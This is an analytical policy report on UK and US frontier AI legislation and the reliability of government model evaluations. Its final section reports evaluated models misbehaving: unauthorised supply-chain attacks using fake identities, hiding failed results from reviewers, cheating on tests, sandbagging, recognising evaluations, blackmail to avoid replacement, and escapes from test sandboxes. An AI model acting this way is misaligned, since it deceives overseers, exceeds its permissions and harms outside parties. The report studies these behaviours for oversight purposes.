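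The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce the rules while AISI supplies technical evidence. Developers might share less with AISI if its researchers could also punish them. However, a separate regulator would need its own technical staff, in a field where governments already struggle to recruit.

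The committee wants elected ministers to set the limits on risk, whereas the EU and California let each developer set its own. The committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Having ministers set the limits would be more democratic and more consistent, but they would have to define an acceptable chance of catastrophe in terms a tester could apply, which no government has yet done.

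The power to pause training would also have limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could not halt a training run in Texas, though it could keep the resulting model off the British market. It could act against a training run inside the UK, but Narayan says Britain lacks the infrastructure for the largest runs.

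The committee presents safety rules as a way to promote growth. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it argues that businesses will not adopt technology they do not trust. The estimate does not show how much of that gain would depend on a safety law, or how much a badly designed law would cost.

Critics of regulation emphasise that it can delay or prevent model releases. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so other British laws or commercial choices must account for its 7%. The four-percentage-point difference is at best a rough guide to how the EU's additional rules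 might affect releases.

By convention the government should reply to the business committee by about mid-January 2027.

### The AI clause in the cyber bill

Ministers proposed one binding measure that touches frontier AI, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It updates the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It also covers data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

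In his October speech, Narayan said the government would amend the bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that he had offered no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She warned that only the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, might have to report incidents.

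The government tabled a new clause within days of the speech. Smith thinks it is dangerously broad. She says that if an energy company or data centre relied on a model, ministers could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. They could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. She also objected that the clause came so late that Parliament had little time to examine it.

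In *Cyber security*, Miller says the clause is too narrow. He is the technology chief of HelmGuard, a company that monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules. According to Miller, the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. A company that never supervised its agent could claim it had no oversight to lose. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the clause would catch, the minister said he might have to write to her.

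Both critics could be right if ministers can use the clause only after a particular kind of incident, but have extensive powers once they can. The clause would then be much more useful for investigating an accident than for preventing one.

If an AI agent escaped from an American developer's test and shut down a British water company, the clause could give ministers a reason to investigate. The clause would probably not apply if the agent attacked a platform like Hugging Face, which is not a British essential service. If the water company stopped the agent before it did any damage, reporting the attempt would be voluntary, according to Miller, even though a near miss can reveal the same weakness as a successful attack.

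The clause also leaves open most of the gaps the business committee identified. According to its critics, it does not give AISI a right to test every frontier model before release, require an independent audit or let a regulator stop a training run. Because it is tied to essential services, it also regulates developers only indirectly. Whether it covers a model would depend partly on who uses the model, although the same model could be just as dangerous when used by someone else.

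The bill had not become law by the start of December. By then, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had exposed that the bill also left out government services. The government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover them.

### AISI's letter

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham to warn that AI companies were using their models to build the next generation, which could speed up development and make it harder to supervise. The government published the letter the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

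In the letter, which Faisal (2026) quotes at length in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the directors wrote that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will always behave as its developers want. Their evidence that AI was taking over AI research came partly from the companies. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI had valued its use of research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Nobody outside the companies had audited either figure. AISI also drew on its own evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model hid failed results from reviewers.

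The argument has two steps. The first is that AI systems are doing more of the work of building their successors. The companies' figures support this, though Anthropic and OpenAI were measuring themselves. The second is that oversight will fall behind. For this, the directors relied on the absence of "reliable evidence" that present methods will keep more capable systems safe. That absence is a sound reason for caution, but it does not show that the methods will fail.

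De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. They also warned that signs of AI systems improving themselves might appear only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If so, a government that waits for clear evidence could act too late, which directly challenges the American insistence on "demonstrable" risks.

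### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham presented the warning on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He used stronger language than the directors had. Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that he told the MPs AI had reached a "tipping point" and could begin to do serious damage.

He also said that AI tools had enabled the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, although investigators had not established who was responsible. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* says he gave no breakdown of the reports, so part of the increase could reflect greater awareness among the organisations that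 report attacks.

Burnham asked other governments to agree on four guardrails. People should keep control of AI systems and be able to notice when something goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public, in areas such as science and medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it.

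Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt these principles in a "Manchester Compact" when its leaders meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other governments and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

The second and third guardrails resemble duties that developers already have under EU law, but Burnham did not propose to impose them in Britain. 10 Downing Street says he "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The only bill it mentions is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so Burnham promised no law on frontier models, although the new cabinet committee could still draft one.

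There is a reasonable case for starting abroad, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and a model that escapes control in one country could attack computers in another. Common standards would also spare developers from preparing different tests for each market. But G20 leaders normally act by consensus, so any compact would need American agreement. Their declarations are not legally binding, so it would still rely on each country to make its own rules. Trump's rejection of global AI regulation in September makes even a voluntary text difficult to agree, unless it is vague enough for him to accept.

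Burnham told the committee that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to respond. Twelve days earlier, the business committee had similarly said that pursuing an international agreement, which it supported, must not delay safeguards at home.

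## July 2025 to December 2026: Congress debates a federal law

In these 18 months Congress neither stopped the states from regulating AI nor passed a frontier law of its own. Most of the politicians and companies that wanted to override state laws wanted light federal rules, while most of those who wanted strong federal rules also wanted to let states go further. A bill needed votes from both groups, but a concession to one usually reduced support in the other.

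### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill, with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and there were only 53 Republican senators.

The Senate's reconciliation rules require each provision to have more than an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws has no such effect, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal broadband money. States that wanted a share of new funds would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Trump borrowed this approach for his executive order that December.

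The Republicans who broke with the plan were mostly concerned about harms other than catastrophe. Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz but abandoned it because she thought it still left children and artists exposed. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked congressional leaders to drop the ban, largely to defend their states' right to legislate.

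On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Marsha Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost, so the tally overstates how many senators disliked the idea.

Republican leaders tried again in November. Trump urged them to put a ban in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, "or pass a separate Bill", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt failed too. Semafor's *Debatable* described the split in the party. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming wanted a national standard that states could go beyond. Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed group Build American AI, replied that start-ups could not cope with about 1,200 state proposals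 and laws.

Most of those were only proposals. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that favours a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The Great American AI Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House gave Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach might lead to legal challenges.

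On 4 June, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which proposed a national standard. Besides frontier models, the draft covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research.

The draft required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety plans and hire licensed independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. The draft would also write CAISI, the federal testing centre, into law and give it $300 million over three years. LawAI, a legal research organisation, noted that the centre would move out of NIST and take on a quasi-regulatory role, overseeing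 the auditors and the disclosure rules.

In exchange, for three years states could not have laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people used AI. The restriction on states and the federal audit and transparency rules would expire together unless Congress renewed them.

A law on development can be hard to tell from a law on use. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm, it would be regulating what they say to users, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue that the law therefore regulated development. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reported.

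According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), two software trade groups supported the draft, while the labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised its preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also ran an advertising campaign in Trahan's state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

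### What the FRONTIER Act requires

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party. The bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), uses the 10^26 threshold from the state laws and divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
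|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check that it did; send the government summaries of risks from internal use; register |
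| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act counts spending as well as revenue, which changes who has to comply. A company that earned $100 million in three years and spent $3 billion on AI would be a large developer under the Act, but it would escape California's heavier duties, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

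The top tier also addresses a weakness in the Illinois audit, which a developer can pass by following a permissive framework. A verification organisation would judge the framework itself. It would assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each.

That test could still permit a lot of risk. Suppose an assessor expected a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and estimated a 1% chance that it would cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $100 billion, so the model would pass on a simple reading of the test. The test also doesn't distinguish between the people who would benefit and those who would suffer the catastrophe.

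The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. It includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, called a model's escape from its developer's test that week "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

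A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and could raise the compute threshold, but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model only for limited periods. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still act on other grounds, so a president might get round this restriction by citing national security more generally.

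Except in such emergencies, the developer decides whether to release a model. ARI objected that this would let a developer release a model that posed a serious threat.

### What Section 9(b) takes from the states

Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases.

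The word "new" is ambiguous. California's SB 53 was already in force, so the state could argue that the law's duties were not new. But the sponsors intended to displace SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names it, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause was aimed at.

If Utah had passed HB 286, the bill that the White House helped to stop in February, Section 9 would void its requirements for safety plans and incident reports. Its requirement for a child-protection plan would probably survive because of the exception for minors. Employees would probably also keep the right to sue that HB 286 offered them, because Section 9 doesn't mention whistleblowers.

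ARI warned that loose drafting could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The text supports that worry, because its incident-reporting part covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not limited to frontier models or catastrophes. A state that required developers of diagnostic software to report dangerous errors might be unable to enforce that rule, even though the federal bill required no such reports. The state could still require reports from hospitals that used the software.

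ARI also objected that states would lose their powers at once, while several federal duties would start later. If Trump signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the government would have until 30 June to create a channel for incident reports. Large developers would not need a framework or an auditor until 1 January 2028. Very large ones would have a further year after the government licensed the first verification organisation with room for clients. Meanwhile, California could be unable to enforce its existing framework rules.

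Unlike the June draft's freeze, Section 9(b)'s ban on state laws has no expiry date. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out that nothing ties the ban to the federal duties either. If a court struck down the disclosure rules as compelled speech, the ban might remain, leaving no rules of that kind at either level. Congress could prevent this by making the ban lapse if the federal duties do.

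The narrower clause won some support. Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release from Trahan carried by Capitol Releases.

### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, 16 days after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would change Section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

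Suppose a state requires an independent audit every three months, and a developer there trains frontier models, earns $1 billion a year and has spent $4 billion on AI in three years. The FRONTIER Act would classify the developer as large, but not very large.

| Federal law | What happens to the state's audit law | Audits the developer needs each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | It stays in force | 4 |
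| June draft | Blocked for three years, or longer if Congress renews the freeze | 2 during the freeze |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Blocked with no end date | 1 |
| Trahan's November version, if it keeps the yearly federal audit | It survives as the stricter rule | 4, or 5 if the federal audit must be separate |

The July bill replaces the developer's four audits with one and guarantees that no other state can add more, but the November version does not include that guarantee.

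It would be harder to say which law was stricter for a very large developer. The state's four audits might check only whether the company followed its own framework, while two federal reports a year would assess whether the framework was good enough.

A federal floor also gives Republicans and companies much less reason to accept the bill. In July Trahan had promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him. Republicans may not all object, since Lummis had argued for a federal floor a year earlier.

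### Money and lobbying

The best-funded industry campaign, Leading the Future, started in 2025. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Semafor, citing the New York Times, reported that it began with $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

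The industry therefore had a large early advantage. But these figures are announced contributions, not the spending totals that such groups file with the Federal Election Commission, so they do not show how much either side spent on a particular race.

Industry spending has also not yet produced the law the industry wanted. The defence-bill attempt failed after Leading the Future had received its funding. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Industry influence better explains why Congress keeps taking up preemption than why the attempts keep failing.

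The industry was not united behind the FRONTIER Act either. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, and that CCIA was not one of them.

### Eight committees

Each House committee considers bills within its own subjects, so a broad bill may need several committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight. The sponsors therefore split it up. The Science Committee approved the parts on research and similar subjects in July, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, in what Obernolte called "a frustratingly slow process."

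Even the narrower FRONTIER Act went to two committees, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December. Splitting the package made each part easier to handle, but it separated the contested safety rules from popular measures that might have helped them pass.

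Democrats face the same rivalry as they prepare to take over the committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become House Speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report, citing Semafor.

### What voters want

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Hendrix reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans held this view. A Republican politician who supports regulation is therefore not going against most of the party's voters.

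The survey did not show whether voters wanted federal or state rules, or whether they wanted rules on frontier models in particular. People worried about deepfakes, jobs or their children's use of chatbots could all have given the same answer.

In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This is stronger evidence that the subject affected votes, but the poll combined two concerns, and a voter angry about a new data centre's electricity use may have no view on audits of frontier models.

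### The November election

Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November by a wide margin. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the next House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 seats in the Senate to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. A simple majority is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overcoming a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto requires a larger one.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
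|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House, if all members vote | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate, if all members vote | 67 | 11 |

Democrats could therefore pass Trahan's revised bill through the House without Obernolte, but a Republican co-author could later help them win over four Republican senators and might also persuade Trump to sign it.

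Trump's allies in Congress have spent 18 months trying to remove state rules, so he would find it difficult to accept a bill that kept the stricter ones. But he signed the September accord, which said it might make sense to turn the companies' promises into law. He might accept audits and incident reporting in return for uniform preemption, though Trahan's November version would undo that trade.

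Democrats have been clearer about investigations than about legislation. Senator Ed Markey wrote that his party would need "to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Democrats and outside groups expect to look into AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and the administration's approval of chip sales to China. These inquiries could produce evidence for a law, since Congress can compel testimony about events that companies had no duty to report, but they could also use up the committees' time.

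Some members of both parties are still interested in new rules. In November, more than two dozen House members joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus led by two Democrats and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The caucus plans to write bills and help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

It is unclear from the election result which bill Democrats would choose. Lieu and his fellow co-chairs had rejected Trahan's June draft, and the full text of the revised bill was not yet public at the end of November. It is also unclear whether a Democratic majority would accept uniform preemption to win Trump's signature.

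The state elections could make a federal agreement more urgent but no easier to reach. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If those states pass frontier AI laws, companies will have more reason to want a federal standard, but only if it replaces the state laws. Democratic governors and legislators would have more reason to oppose such a standard, because it would override more of their own laws.

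At the December panel in Washington, Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, according to Keith. EPIC's Alan Butler did not expect a bill to become law in that time either. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. The FRONTIER Act and any other pending bills will lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

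## Can tests of frontier models carry legal weight?

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Britain's business committee wants independent experts to examine safety evidence before a developer deploys a high-risk system. Both proposals would work only if someone can test a frontier model well enough for a regulator to act on the result. Much of the public evidence about such tests comes from Britain's AISI, which has tested many of the leading models without a legal right to see them.

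### What a government test consists of

The developer first gives the evaluators a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Training often continues afterwards, so customers may get a stronger model than the one the evaluators tested. The research organisation Epoch AI found that this difference had confused an argument about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 was much stronger.

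The evaluators then choose tasks. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* includes tests of whether a model can copy itself online or deceive people. For hacking, AISI has 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such puzzles were too simple and left out the defenders who watch for intruders. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must move from one computer to the next.

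Scoring is easy in hacking tests, because the model either retrieves a hidden string of text, called a flag, or doesn't. It is harder in biology, where evaluators can't stage a real attack and instead measure abilities that might contribute to one. The UK government reported in December 2025 that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work. A regulator would still have to judge how much these abilities would help someone build a biological weapon.

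Finally, the evaluators decide whether to turn the safeguards off, to learn what the model can do, or leave them on, to learn how hard they are to get around. A New York Times report in The Indian Express describes a test with the safeguards on, in which AISI staff sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. They also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

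For an open-weight model, the test result with safeguards off matters most, because people who download the weights can often remove the safeguards. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested one such model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That plan left at most 11 days after the release to act on a bad result before the weights became public.

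### AISI's results

In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

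AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, the later checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", where the first checkpoint had got stuck.

Those networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has security controls and no planted route for the attacker. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy.

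| Test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, first Mythos Preview checkpoint | Weakly defended network; up to 100 million tokens per attempt | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, later checkpoint | Same network | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened network; safeguards and internet off | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | Same network and conditions | 11 of 11 completed runs |
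| Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same network | None |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

In September AISI had published a different kind of result, on whether a model would attack targets without permission. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software the target uses, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate filters designed to block such activity.

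Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out the full attack.

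### What ten runs can show

Suppose Mythos Preview has a fixed chance, p, of finishing The Last Ones. Three successes in ten attempts give a best estimate of 30%, but many other values of p could easily produce the same result. A 95% interval leaves out values that would make the result very surprising. One standard method finds its two ends like this:

Lower end: the chance of 3 or more successes is 2.5% when p ≈ 0.07

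Upper end: the chance of 3 or fewer successes is 2.5% when p ≈ 0.65

The earlier checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The later checkpoint succeeded in six of ten, which gives an overlapping interval of about 26% to 88%. If the two were equally good, nine successes would still be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI had other reason to think the later checkpoint was stronger, since it also finished Cooling Tower.

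On this evidence, a regulator could not confidently enforce a law against either checkpoint if the law applied to models with a success rate above 50%. One genuine success would be enough if the law instead applied to any model that could complete the attack.

It is much harder to show that something almost never happens. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs:

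0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

So after 300 clean runs, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That may sound reassuring, but a model that carried out a million tasks a day could still fail almost 10,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs:

0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million. They would take 53 years if run one after another, or 19 days with 1,000 running at once.

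The runs would also have to resemble real use. Repeating one scenario 30,000 times says little about how the model behaves in another.

Developers can already run cheaper tests on a larger scale. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. In one case it modified a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system. An evaluator who ran 300 of those tasks, chosen at random, would have had about an 83% chance of seeing no serious flags.

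### Models that recognise a test

The calculations above assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That assumption could be false if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, making pre-release testing less reliable.

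In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent it had placed in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, had identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite initial precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses a related problem, metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. In September OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

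Evaluation awareness could have made AISI's supply-chain result too high or too low. Astra might have attacked because it suspected that no real people would be harmed, in which case 29.2% overstates the danger. It might also have held back in some runs because it suspected that it was being watched. AISI called evaluation awareness the main limitation of its results. After reading the transcripts and comparing them with earlier incidents, AISI thought it possible that Astra would attempt a similar attack outside a simulation.

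This uncertainty weakens good results more than bad ones. A model that behaves well may have done so only because it noticed the test, but if it attacks a forbidden target, the regulator knows that its training did not reliably prevent this. High scores on capability tests are also harder to fake than low ones, because a model cannot pretend to have broken into a network but can deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging in December 2025, so a regulator could ask evaluators to check for it before accepting a low score.

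Even when a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, the design of a scenario can determine the result. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers a dispute over studies of scheming, which means a model secretly pursuing its own aims. AISI had questioned the rigour of some of this work. In one study, Anthropic researchers put models in a position where blackmail could save them from being replaced. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, said the team kept closing off other options until the harmful one was the best available, but that the model could still have accepted being replaced.

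A result like that is a good reason to investigate a model further, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail an ordinary customer.

### Tests that are too easy and scores that are too low

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve its Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have doubled during the five months AISI spent building the range.

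AISI's shorter tasks had already become too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of them every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate the length of the tasks they could handle. The limit therefore keeps scores comparable over time but understates what a model can do.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. An evaluator who gives a model too little computing time or poor software tools may miss a capability that an attacker with more money would find. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed. AISI also thought the Astra models could probably do more on Zero Energy than it had observed.

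Other errors make scores too high. A model can pass a test by exploiting a fault in it instead of showing the skill it was meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported such behaviour in all its capability evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Evaluators can catch much of this cheating by reading records of what the model did, and CAISI has built a tool that searches old records for it.

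Harder tests exist. The testing company Irregular has models attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither Astra nor the comparison model solved any challenge in the hardest category, Elite. OpenAI replaced a test on which Astra had scored 100%, partly because the model might have seen the answers in training. The new version used 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra also found two previously unreported flaws.

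If a regulator wrote one of these tests into law, the test could be useless within a year. The EU's AI Act avoids this by requiring developers to use up-to-date methods and not specifying a test. That keeps the duty current but leaves developers less certain about how much testing is enough.

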